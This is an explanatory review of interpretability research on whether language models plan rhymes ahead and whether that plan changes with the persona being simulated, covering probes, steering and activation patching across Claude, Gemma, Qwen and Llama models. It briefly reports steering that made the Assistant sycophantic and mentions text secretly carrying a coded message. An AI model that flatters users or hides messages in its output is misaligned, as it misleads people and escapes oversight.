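# Testing whether a language model's internal planning follows the speaker it simulates

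## Whose plan a language model forms when it writes as someone else

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Experiments on rhyming verse show that some of these models carry information about the last word of a line before they produce the words leading up to it, and that in some of them this information helps cause the model to write that word. The same model can also write as many different people, including good and bad poets. This raises the question of whether its plan changes with the person it is writing as or forms in the same way regardless.

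*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses a couplet that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and gives "and hoped that dawn would end the night" as a suitable second line. If a sentence before the couplet describes the writer as a prize-winning poet, a capable model should produce a second line at least that good. If the sentence instead describes someone who has never managed to rhyme, the model might write "and went inside because it was so dark" (an invented example). The network and the first line are the same in both cases, and only the persona prompt, the text that specifies who is writing, differs. A persona swap changes the speaker but keeps the task and the rest of the text the same. Skill conditioning is a persona swap that changes only the speaker's ability.

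### The predictor and the speaker

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and so on. The break at the end of a line of verse is a token too. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model's job as a conditional probability:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

A language model computes the probability of each candidate for the next token, given all the tokens so far. To write a whole line, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This procedure doesn't require a plan. The network could produce "and hoped that dawn would end the" without any internal representation of the line's ending, and arrive at a rhyme only at the last token. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) classifies this as improvisation.

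Developers train these networks in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. Post-training then adjusts the network on dialogues between a user and a character called "the Assistant". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, treat the Assistant as one of the many characters the base model learned to write, though they are unsure how completely this describes chatbots. The difference matters for the couplet because a base model with "by a prize-winning poet" in its prompt continues a page of verse, while a chatbot told to write like a bad poet may produce the Assistant's imitation of a bad poet, which puts one character inside another. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, mentions an experiment with such nesting,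 in which a model simulated an expert, who simulated a child, who in turn simulated a friend.

Here, "the predictor" means the trained network as a whole, which computes the probabilities, and "the speaker" means the character whose words the predictor is currently producing. A bad couplet is evidence about the speaker but, by itself, only weak evidence about the predictor. As a rule of method, Milička takes the statement that a language model "cannot" do something to mean only that nobody has found a simulated entity that can. For example, Jacopin reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, never rhymed when the prompt held a single line but rhymed 78 percent of the time when a finished couplet came first.

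The distinction comes from a few texts published in 2022 and 2023. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus called the network a simulator and its characters simulacra. According to janus, a predictor can simulate agents with any level of skill up to the limit of its own power. A network that rhymes well could then portray someone who rhymes badly, though not the other way round. Shanahan and colleagues recast the idea as role-play and took no position on whether the network represents its characters explicitly.

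*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) reaches a similar view from statistics. A large body of text comes from many authors who contradict each other, while a single document mostly agrees with itself, so a network that predicts well has to infer what sort of author is writing. Andreas demonstrated this on a toy encyclopedia in which some authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed both. He trained a small network of an older design on 10,000 short documents with no author labels. A linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's activity at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89 percent of the time. So the network represented its speaker, and the representation affected what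 it wrote. However, the toy authors differ in their beliefs, not in their abilities, and listing propositions requires no planning.

The encyclopedia suggests a simple formula for an ideal predictor. Let c be the text so far and s a possible speaker. Then:

P(next token | c) = Σₛ P(s | c) × P(next token | c, s)

A persona prompt shifts the weights P(s | c) towards prize-winning poets or towards people who cannot rhyme. But the formula describes only the network's output probabilities. A network could produce the same probabilities with a separate planning routine for each kind of speaker, or with a single routine shared by all speakers and a later adjustment for the bad poets. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the network's internal activity.

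### How researchers look inside

A language model is a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma 2 2B. Within each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms the information at each position separately. When the model processes the line break after "fright", attention can bring in information about how that word sounds and possibly about the writer.

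Each layer adds its results to a running total, a list of numbers for every token position. That total is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the update from one layer to the next, which in simplified form is:

xˡ⁺¹ = xˡ + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer adds to the total, so a late layer can still read what an early layer contributed about "fright", unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

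Researchers try to break this activity down into features. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activity that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "words that rhyme with fright" or the word "night". In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Naseem describes a common hypothesis that networks hold more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

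A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activity. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activity at the line break, on average eight tokens before the word appeared. If the rhyme word were "night", a successful probe would predict it before the second line began. Naseem warns that a probe's success does not show that the network uses the information.

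Two other methods test for causes by changing the network's activity. Steering adds or suppresses a chosen pattern while the network runs. A researcher might strengthen the feature for "green" at the line break after "fright" and see whether the second line now ends in "green". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote poems, and the model often wrote a different line that ended in the new word.

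Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another run of the same model. For example, a researcher runs the model once on the "fright" couplet and once on a couplet whose first line ends in "rain", then copies the activity at the line break from the "rain" run into the "fright" run. If the second line now tends to end in "pain" or "again", the copied activity carried the rhyme, and the patched position and layer form a planning site, meaning a place where changing the activity changes the planned word. In cross-persona patching, the two runs have different speakers, so a researcher could copy activity from the prize-winning poet's run into the bad rhymer's.

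Probes can find information in a model that patching shows it doesn't use. In Ma and Rui's experiments, the largest model of each of three families carried rhyme information at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. The others kept drawing on the rhyme word at the end of the first line. The term "plan representation" is therefore reserved for internal activity that both represents a later word and helps cause it. In forward planning, activity representing "night" causes the model to write "night". In backward planning, that activity also shapes the words leading up to it, such as "dawn would end the". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen-3 models can do one without much of the other when rhyming. Backward planning may also depend on the task. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports it in question answering, where models chose "a" or "an" to suit a noun they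 had not yet written.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together do a job. Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B carry most of the rhyme information from the last word of the first line to the line break. A planning circuit is the larger set of parts that forms a plan representation and acts on it. It would include the parts that turn the sound of "fright" into "night" and the parts that steer the rest of the line towards that word.

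### What can change with the speaker

With these tools, we can split the question about the two poets into several. The most obvious is which word, if any, the network has planned for the end of the line. For the prize-winning poet, it could be "night" or a less expected rhyme. For the person who cannot rhyme, it could be "dark", or there could be no planned word.

Whether the network uses the same parts to plan for each speaker is a separate question. The parts that lead from "fright" to "night" when it writes as the poet may also lead from "fright" to "dark" when it writes as the bad rhymer, with the persona prompt as one more input. Or each speaker may depend on its own parts. The planned word is weak evidence either way, because two speakers could reach "night" through different circuits, and a single circuit could produce "night" for one speaker and "dark" for the other.

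The plan may also fail to determine the output. Suppose that the activity at the line break represents "night" in both runs. In the poet's run, the line leads up to that word. In the bad rhymer's run, something in a later layer or further along the line changes the output to "dark". It would then be odd to call "night" the speaker's plan, since this speaker never finds the rhyme. It would look more like something the predictor produces and then suppresses when portraying this speaker.

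Activity with no effect on the output is not, strictly speaking, a plan representation, so calling it an unused plan requires evidence that it could have worked. Cross-persona patching can provide some evidence. The researcher removes the poet's own activity for "night" and patches in the activity from the bad rhymer's line break. If the poet's run still produces "night", the bad rhymer's run held a usable plan. If it doesn't, the probe may have picked up only a trace of "fright".

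### Why the finished line cannot settle it

A language model could produce the same line, "And went inside because it was so dark", in at least three ways. It may have had no plan and continued until the sentence was complete. It may have had a bad plan, "dark", from the start. Or it may have had a good plan, "night", and not used it.

Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know the figure is wrong and want the character to be mistaken, or may believe it. They add a stranger possibility, that the text serves some other purpose, such as a coded message. For the couplet, we could easily remove some of this ambiguity by checking whether the same predictor rhymes well when it writes as the prize-winning poet. If it does, a general inability to rhyme does not explain the bad line. That check doesn't show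 whether the rhyme was present inside the network while it wrote as the bad rhymer.

An example from Andreas, which uses a version of GPT-3, comes closer. The prompt describes Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is a physicist, the model continues with the correct prediction that both fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model writes that Pat expects the ball to land first, then adds narration explaining why this is incorrect. The model evidently had access to physics that the second Pat lacked. But the correction comes after the mistake, so the text doesn't show whether the right answer was already active when the model wrote the wrong one.

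Repeated sampling provides somewhat more evidence. Shanahan and colleagues consider a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot thinks of an object and the user tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If it generates that last reply again, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, which is hard to reconcile with a choice made at the start. Repeated sampling is less informative for verse. If a researcher generates the poet's second line a hundred times and most versions end in "night", the network may have had that word ready at the line break each time, or "fright" and the words along the way may have made "night" the likeliest ending by the end of the line. More samples would give a better estimate of how often each ending occurs, but both explanations can fit the same frequencies.

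Experiments of varying quality have tested separate parts of this subject. There is good evidence that a persona prompt changes how well a model performs, at least in its outputs. Andreas cites tests by Lin and colleagues in which the share of truthful answers rose from about 38 to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 percent when it contained conspiracy theories. Those models are now old, and the researchers did not examine their plans. There is also causal evidence that networks represent traits of their characters. Marks and colleagues review studies in which the Assistant began to show traits such as sycophancy after researchers added the internal patterns for them. Several groups have found rhyme plans by intervening on the activity inside models, though they disagree about where the plans are located and which models have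 them.

The poet test is a proposed experiment that would change the speaker and measure the language model's plan. It would decide between two hypotheses, that the plan follows the speaker or that the model plans the same way for every speaker. The closest experimental evidence comes from chess networks that take a player's rating as an input, where the plan concerns a later move instead of a rhyme.

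## What each account predicts when the speaker changes

The hypothesis that the plan follows the speaker is too broad to test, because the planned word and the parts of the model that plan it can change separately. A test needs narrower accounts, and each must fit the formula for an ideal predictor, which is the sum of P(s | c) × P(next token | c, s) over all possible speakers s, where c is the text so far. P(s | c) is the weight on speaker s, meaning how strongly the text so far points to that speaker, and the weights add up to 1. P(next token | c, s) is the probability that speaker s would write that token next. The same sum works for longer stretches of text, so it also gives the probability that the second line ends in a rhyme.

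### How a persona prompt shifts the weights

Suppose there are only two possible speakers, a good poet who rhymes 95 percent of the time and a bad rhymer who manages it 10 percent of the time (all the numbers in this example are invented). With no persona prompt the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the chance of a rhyme is:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

Now add a sentence that describes the writer as someone who has never managed to rhyme. Suppose that such a sentence is 20 times as likely to appear above a bad rhymer's couplet as above a good poet's. The odds in favour of the bad rhymer start at 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies them by 20, which makes them 5 to 1, so the weights become 5/6 for the bad rhymer and 1/6 for the poet:

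(1/6) × 0.95 + (5/6) × 0.10 ≈ 0.24

The persona prompt leaves how well each speaker rhymes unchanged, and the poet still accounts for about two thirds of the remaining rhymes. The weights on the two speakers keep changing as the line goes on, because each new word is further evidence about who is writing.

Real models can behave much like this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from a persona such as a narcissist. The model's probability of answering as the persona rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. Steering the model towards the persona shifted this curve, as if it had changed the starting odds. A fitted Bayesian model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the network's probabilities on held-out data. For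 the poet test, this suggests that a few bad couplets in the prompt might leave most of the probability on a competent speaker, and that a few more could suddenly shift most of it to a bad one.

But the formula constrains only the outputs, so a network could arrive at 0.24 without representing two speakers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical functions. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms matched the same network. At least five accounts of the plan could likewise predict the same 0.24.

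### Five accounts of the plan

On the first account, late adjustment, the network forms the same plan for every speaker, and the speaker's skill affects only the layers near the output. After "fright", the network plans "night" for both the poet and the bad rhymer, but those late layers block the rhyme when the bad rhymer is writing. The words before the ending might still lead up to "night", as in "and hoped that dawn would end the day", where "day" replaces "night".

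Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a similar pattern in simpler tasks. They gave older models such as GPT-J classification examples with either right or wrong labels, then read off the models' predictions layer by layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with both kinds of labels, but after a certain layer it fell when the labels were wrong. Removing five late attention heads closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap on average. More recently, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that the right answer can be readable in a model's middle layers even when the model doesn't select it in the end. Neither result involves planning a line of text.

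There is also some evidence that speakers matter earlier in the network. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave small models multiple-choice questions and changed one word in the prompt, such as "good student" to "bad student". For questions that one persona got right and another got wrong, they copied activations between the two runs. In Llama 3.2 1B, the largest effects came from early feed-forward layers and middle attention layers. However, the persona's effect on the answers was tiny, and information about a speaker could enter early but affect the plan only late.

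A shared planner would be one circuit that takes the speaker as an input and produces different plans for different speakers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, describe a similar arrangement for beliefs. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, then asked about either Anna's belief or the facts. One small slice of the network's activity held the colour, whichever question they asked. A slice fitted to answers about belief kept 89 to 95 percent of its effect on answers about reality. Other slices, at the position of the question, selected between belief and reality without carrying a colour. A shared planner could similarly store the planned word in one form and let the speaker determine which word goes there. But a colour supplied by the text is much easier to find than a rhyme the model has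 to work out.

If speakers have separate planners, each speaker has its own circuit. Marks and colleagues describe a loosely related idea, a network with "persona submodules", but they also review evidence that characters share many of the same internal representations. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts by keeping only the connections most important for a given personality. In Llama-2-13B, the selections for opposite personality types differed by only about 0.75 to 1.34 percent on average. A small difference could still matter, but this looks more like a largely shared network with some specialised connections. Another version of their method assigns contested connections to whichever personality uses them more, so the method itself creates some of the separation it finds. They did not test skill or planning.

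The missing-plan account holds that the network plans for skilled speakers but does so weakly or not at all for unskilled ones, so it would improvise the bad rhymer's line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where they had to choose "an" to suit the later word "accountant". When the 4B and 8B models wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer active planning features than when they chose correctly. The 14B model had many active in both cases. Failures within one model family therefore occurred both with and without a plan. However, these were failures of the predictor itself, since the models had not been asked to write as an incompetent speaker.

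Finally, the predictor may plan the failure to rhyme. It would identify the sounds that rhyme with "fright" and choose "dark" because it has none of them. A shared planner that gives little weight to rhyme when writing as the bad rhymer might sometimes rhyme by accident, whereas a network planning a failure should avoid even accidental rhymes. Language models can make systematic mistakes. When Halawi and colleagues consistently swapped the labels in their examples, GPT-J increasingly gave the swapped label instead of making random errors, though copying a wrong label from the prompt is not the same as planning one.

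The table gives each account's predictions for the "fright" couplet. Presence is whether a probe can find a later word at the planning site, and content is which word it finds. Causal effect is whether changing the activity there changes how the line ends, and transfer is what happens when a researcher patches that activity into the other speaker's run.

| Account | Presence | Content | Causal effect | Transfer between speakers |
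|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late adjustment | Equally strong for both | "Night" for both | Strong for the poet; weak for the bad rhymer unless the researcher also disables the late adjustment | The bad rhymer's plan works in the poet's run, but the poet's plan doesn't make the bad rhymer rhyme |
| Shared planner | Present for both | "Night" for the poet, "dark" for the bad rhymer | Strong for both, through the same parts | Works both ways, and the recipient writes the donor's word |
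| Separate planners | Present for both | The same word or different words | Strong for both, through different parts | Weak, unless the circuits store their plans in the same form |
| Missing plan | Present for the poet; weak or absent for the bad rhymer | "Night" for the poet; for the bad rhymer no particular word, perhaps a trace of the sound of "fright" | Strong for the poet; little or none for the bad rhymer | The poet's plan may make the bad rhymer rhyme, but the bad rhymer's activity supplies no plan to the poet |
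| Planned failure | Present for both | "Night" for the poet; "dark" for the bad rhymer, along with the sound to avoid | Strong for both; removing the sound to avoid makes accidental rhymes more common for the bad rhymer | The poet's run ends in the bad rhymer's non-rhyming word, and the poet's plan makes the bad rhymer rhyme |

These predictions apply only if the model has a working plan when it writes as the poet. Ma and Rui's best patch at the line break redirected Gemma-3-27B to another rhyme in 63 percent of samples, but it almost never redirected the largest Qwen and Llama models. If a researcher tested only the bad rhymer in one of those two models, the result would look like late adjustment, because the rhyme would be readable but wouldn't affect the ending, even though the poet's run would show the same thing. Even in Gemma, the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent across the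 five pairs of prompts, so a modest difference between speakers could easily come from the choice of couplets.

### Accounts that look alike

The network's activity will differ between the two runs under every account, if only because the prompts contain different words, so a simple comparison can't distinguish a shared planner from separate ones. Mapping a circuit for each speaker may not be enough either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the input can lead a search to structurally different circuits that do the same job interchangeably. The paper calls this "phantom specialization". A more useful test is to disable the parts that matter for the poet's plan while the model writes as the bad rhymer, and then do the reverse. If the planners are separate, disabling one should leave the other working. Successfully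 transferring a finished plan between runs is weaker evidence of a shared planner, because two circuits could form the plan separately but store it in the same way.

If a probe finds "night" in the bad rhymer's run, the result could fit either late adjustment or a missing plan, because the probe may have picked up only a trace of "fright". Cross-persona patching distinguishes the two best when each run uses a different rhyme. For example, the bad rhymer's first line could end in "rain" and the poet's in "fright". If patching the bad rhymer's activity into the poet's run makes the poet write "pain", that rhyme can't have come from the poet's own first line. The evidence would be stronger if "pain" became more likely than other words that rhyme with "rain", since a general shift towards those words could mean that only the sound had transferred.

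A successful late repair can't establish late adjustment either. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that takes a player's rating as an input. Retraining only its final layer greatly improved its moves at low ratings. This shows that the earlier layers still contained enough information for a new final layer to choose better moves. It doesn't show that the network normally adjusts for skill at the end, because the rating enters every transformer block. To distinguish late adjustment from a shared planner that keeps such information, a researcher would have to patch the speakers' activity layer by layer and find where their planned words first diverge.

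The model could have "dark" ready at the line break under either a shared planner or a planned failure. A researcher can tell these accounts apart by changing the first line so that "dark" would rhyme, for example to "She heard a sudden, distant bark". A bad rhymer who pays no attention to rhyme could still end the couplet with "because it was so dark". If the failure is planned, the ending should change to something like "because it was so late". The comparison needs many couplets, because "dark" may fit the meaning of some first lines better than others.

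If patching at the line break has little effect on the bad rhymer's line, the network may have no plan, or the plan may be stored somewhere else. *What's the plan?* suggests that some information about the rhyme passes directly from the end of the first line to later positions, bypassing the line break. Patching at those later positions as well would show whether the plan is missing or stored elsewhere.

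### What a mixed result would look like

These accounts can all be true at once. A network could use a shared circuit to find rhymes, extra components to choose better ones for a skilled poet, and a late adjustment to spoil some rhymes for a bad rhymer. Training rewards accurate predictions and doesn't require a single mechanism. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that the Qwen-3 models had different mechanisms for different planning tasks and suggests that they acquired these abilities piecemeal.

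Chess gives a mixed result for skill. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, disabled attention heads one at a time in Maia-3, another network that takes a rating as an input. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, one head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. The contributions of two deeper heads grew four- to eightfold as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. Taken alone, the early head would favour a shared mechanism and the deeper heads could suggest separate ones. Litman thinks the network probably isn't switching to wholly new circuits. Because a fork is a single move, this experiment concerns how the network chooses a move, not how it plans several ahead.

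A mixture of speakers can also produce partial results. With a fixed prompt, the network's activity at the line break is the same each time the researcher samples the second line. If some weight remains on the poet, that activity may represent both words at once, "dark" strongly and "night" weakly. The words sampled next can then shift the line towards one speaker or the other.

Suppose that patching in a new rhyme at the line break changes the ending in 60 out of 100 lines by the poet but only 20 out of 100 by the bad rhymer. This could mean that the bad rhymer has a weak plan, or that late layers usually block a strong one. The 1/6 weight left on the poet in the earlier example could also account for about 10 of the 20 changed lines, if the patch worked as well for that share as it does for the poet alone. A stronger persona prompt should reduce that weight. If the number of changed lines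 then fell almost to zero, the bad rhymer probably had no plan at the line break that affected the ending. If it stayed near 10, and disabling parts of the late layers raised it towards 60, the result would favour late adjustment.

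## Finding a plan to measure

The poet test only makes sense in a model that already plans, so a researcher should first find a plan in the model's ordinary writing. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, and a researcher who searches every layer and token position for the largest difference between speakers will probably find a large one by chance. It is safer to choose the layer and position using couplets written without a persona prompt, and then test the speakers on new couplets.

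Even a prompt without a persona implies a speaker. "A rhyming couplet:" suggests a writer who can rhyme, so the ideal predictor's formula probably puts most of its weight on competent speakers. If the model doesn't plan when simulating them, it is unlikely to plan when simulating the bad rhymer.

### What counts as a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires the same internal representation to cause the model to write a later word (forward planning) and to shape the words leading up to it (backward planning). Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" after "is", the model planned forward. But it didn't plan backward, because it would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

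Other researchers use a looser standard. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues trained probes to predict features of a model's whole response, such as its length or the choice of character in a story, from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. They call this planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* objects that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such a model needs no plan.

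It then repeats a probing experiment of this type and adds a causal test. Several models had to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the last token of the prompt, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the second animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases. The words before the animal didn't suggest a plan either. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

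*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses a stricter test, which looks for a feature that represents one specific later word. Suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one other token before the planned word, and must remove the planned word from the output. The paper also has a "can't say" category, which includes cases where the planned word already appears in the prompt, because the feature may only reflect the prompt. Rhyme raises a similar problem because the first line supplies the sound, though not the word.

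### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues produced the first causal evidence of rhyme planning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced much of the cause of "rabbit" to the line break, before the second line had begun. The end of "grab it" activated features for words with that rhyme, which activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for sound and meaning only when it reached the last word.

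When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with the ending because, in the original run, the "rabbit" features had promoted a group of features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". So in this couplet the model used the same representation for both forward and backward planning.

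The researchers also tested where the plan was by suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" at different tokens, one at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. In one case, it followed "There once was a bot named Claude," with "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". One of the lines they list as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

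The 70 percent figure measures how often researchers could impose a plan, not how often the model makes one itself. Injecting "green" shows that the line break can hold a plan, but the evidence that the model had already stored one there comes from suppressing "rabbit". The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, which gives only a rough idea of how often the model plans unprompted. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their tool may have missed the features. That tool, a cross-layer transcoder, is a second network trained to reproduce the output of the feed-forward blocks using features that people can interpret. Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the same model.

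### Rhymes in open models

*What's the plan?* replaces the transcoder with a much simpler method and applies it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose ten rhyme families, which are groups of words that all rhyme with each other, and collected 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of the lines to calculate steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer a model from words like "sick" to words like "pain", they calculated:

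v = 1.5 × (average activity for "pain" lines − average activity for "sick" lines)

Both averages come from the same layer and the same token position, either the last word of the first line or the line break. The researchers then gave the model a new first line from the "sick" family, added v to the residual stream at that one token, and let the model write the second line. In nearly every model, the second line rhymed with "pain" about as often as an unsteered second line rhymed with its own first line. The exceptions were among the models that were worst at rhyming.

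That tests forward planning. For backward planning, *What's the plan?* introduces a regeneration test. For example, a model wrote the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model complete the remaining text, which no longer shows that the ending should rhyme. If the model still produces an "-ick" word more often than chance, the remaining words must have been leading towards one. The researchers estimate chance from how often words from the other rhyme families appear in the same position.

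All 23 models beat chance. Lines written under steering also led towards the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led towards their own rhymes. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the third word on.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reaches a more negative conclusion about couplets. It tested five Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent if a matching vowel counted. Its circuit seems to retrieve the rhyme late rather than plan for it. The model writes most of the second line with little influence from the ending. Then features that detect the approaching end of the line become active and direct attention back to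 the end of the first line, which brings the rhyming sound forward.

Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent success at rhyming without steering. To test backward planning, the researchers took the original second line and the one written under steering, removed the last word of each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme in both. If the model had written the steered line to prepare for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more easily after that line. It did about equally well with either line.

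The larger Qwen models do show traces of planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers used features like this to steer the models in children's stories, the models sometimes built a phrase around the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even the 14B model produced the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context in only about 10 percent of cases.

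Ma and Rui focus on position. They patched a different rhyme into 14 models, at either the last word of the first line or the line break. The table shows some of their results from patching every layer at once. Each figure is the percentage of 100 second lines that used the patched-in rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 | 0 |
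| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Patching single layers of Gemma-3-27B shows where the change happens. In the early layers, a patch at the last word redirects the rhyme and a patch at the line break does nothing. Around layer 30, the effect moves from the last word to the line break. Patching the line break works best at layer 33, with a success rate of 0.63 (95 percent interval 0.48 to 0.78). To check that the rhyme itself caused such effects, Ma and Rui patched in zeros, or activity from a sentence about the weather, at the last word in two of the models. Neither produced the target rhyme more than occasionally.

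Their experiment is better evidence of forward planning than of backward planning, because they scored only the rhyme and their prompts already supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they".

The clearest case of improvisation comes from a much smaller model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave it the carrot line, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of the features the researchers tested met their criteria for planning. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final step, where they seem to have combined the sound of "grab it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to".

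Jacopin found something similar in the base version of the same model and in Llama 3.2 1B. He could redirect the rhyme by intervening at the last token before the rhyming word, in one case raising the probability of "around" from almost nothing to 0.48. The same intervention at the line break had no effect. An early version of his paper called that last token a planning site, but he withdrew the term in July 2026. The effect would not count as planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* either, because that paper's definition requires the planned word to come later than the next token.

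### Why the papers seem to disagree

*What's the plan?* finds planning in all 23 of its models, while Ma and Rui find a working plan at the line break in only one of 14. Most of that gap comes from where they looked, and the two papers agree wherever they measured the same thing. *What's the plan?* used whichever position and layer worked best for each model, and that position was usually the last word of the first line. At the line break, its steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2 9B, and Gemma 3 27B is the model in which they found a plan. When they repeated their experiment with steering vectors instead of patching, Gemma 3 27B again stood out from the largest Qwen and Llama models, with a success rate of 85 to 95 percent at the line break across layers 30 to 40.

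Much of the disagreement over Qwen comes from how backward planning is defined. A model passes the regeneration test if its second line points towards its rhyme more than chance would predict, so even a weak effect is enough. To pass the test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a steered line must help the model reach the new rhyme better than the original line does, which takes a stronger effect. A Qwen model that only adjusts the last few words could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

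The choice of tool also matters, mainly for negative results, because a method that searches for features can miss a plan if it misses the features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* identified rhyme features with a rule that, according to the paper, finds only a moderate share of them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examined a single couplet, and it used autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to study the instruction-tuned version. Patching all the activity at a token doesn't depend on finding features, but it copies everything else at that token along with the rhyme.

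Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models. With the same method and prompts, the line break had no effect in Gemma-3-12B but a large effect in Gemma-3-27B. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama-3 70B is larger than both and still relies on the last word. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is the architecture or the training.

### The rhyme is already in the text

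The most serious problem for the poet test is that "fright" is in the prompt whoever is speaking. Attention heads may carry information about its sound to the line break even if nothing later uses it. Ma and Rui offer this as a possible explanation of their own probing results, and it fits the results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B well, where the probes succeed but patching at the same place has almost no effect.

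In a persona swap, the probe would detect "-ight" equally well for the poet and the bad rhymer. A researcher could easily mistake this result for late adjustment.

Patching at that last word has a related problem. Several of the successful patches that Ma and Rui list are in layers 0, 1 and 2, where the activity at "fright" probably represents little more than the word itself. Copying it into another run is then almost the same as editing the first line. If the second line's rhyme changes to match, this shows only that the model rhymes with its input, which was already clear. In *What's the plan?*, steering at the last word also tends to work in the lower layers. The regeneration test adds evidence that the sound influences the rest of the line, but a model could produce that effect by attending to "fright" as it writes each word, without ever choosing an ending in advance.

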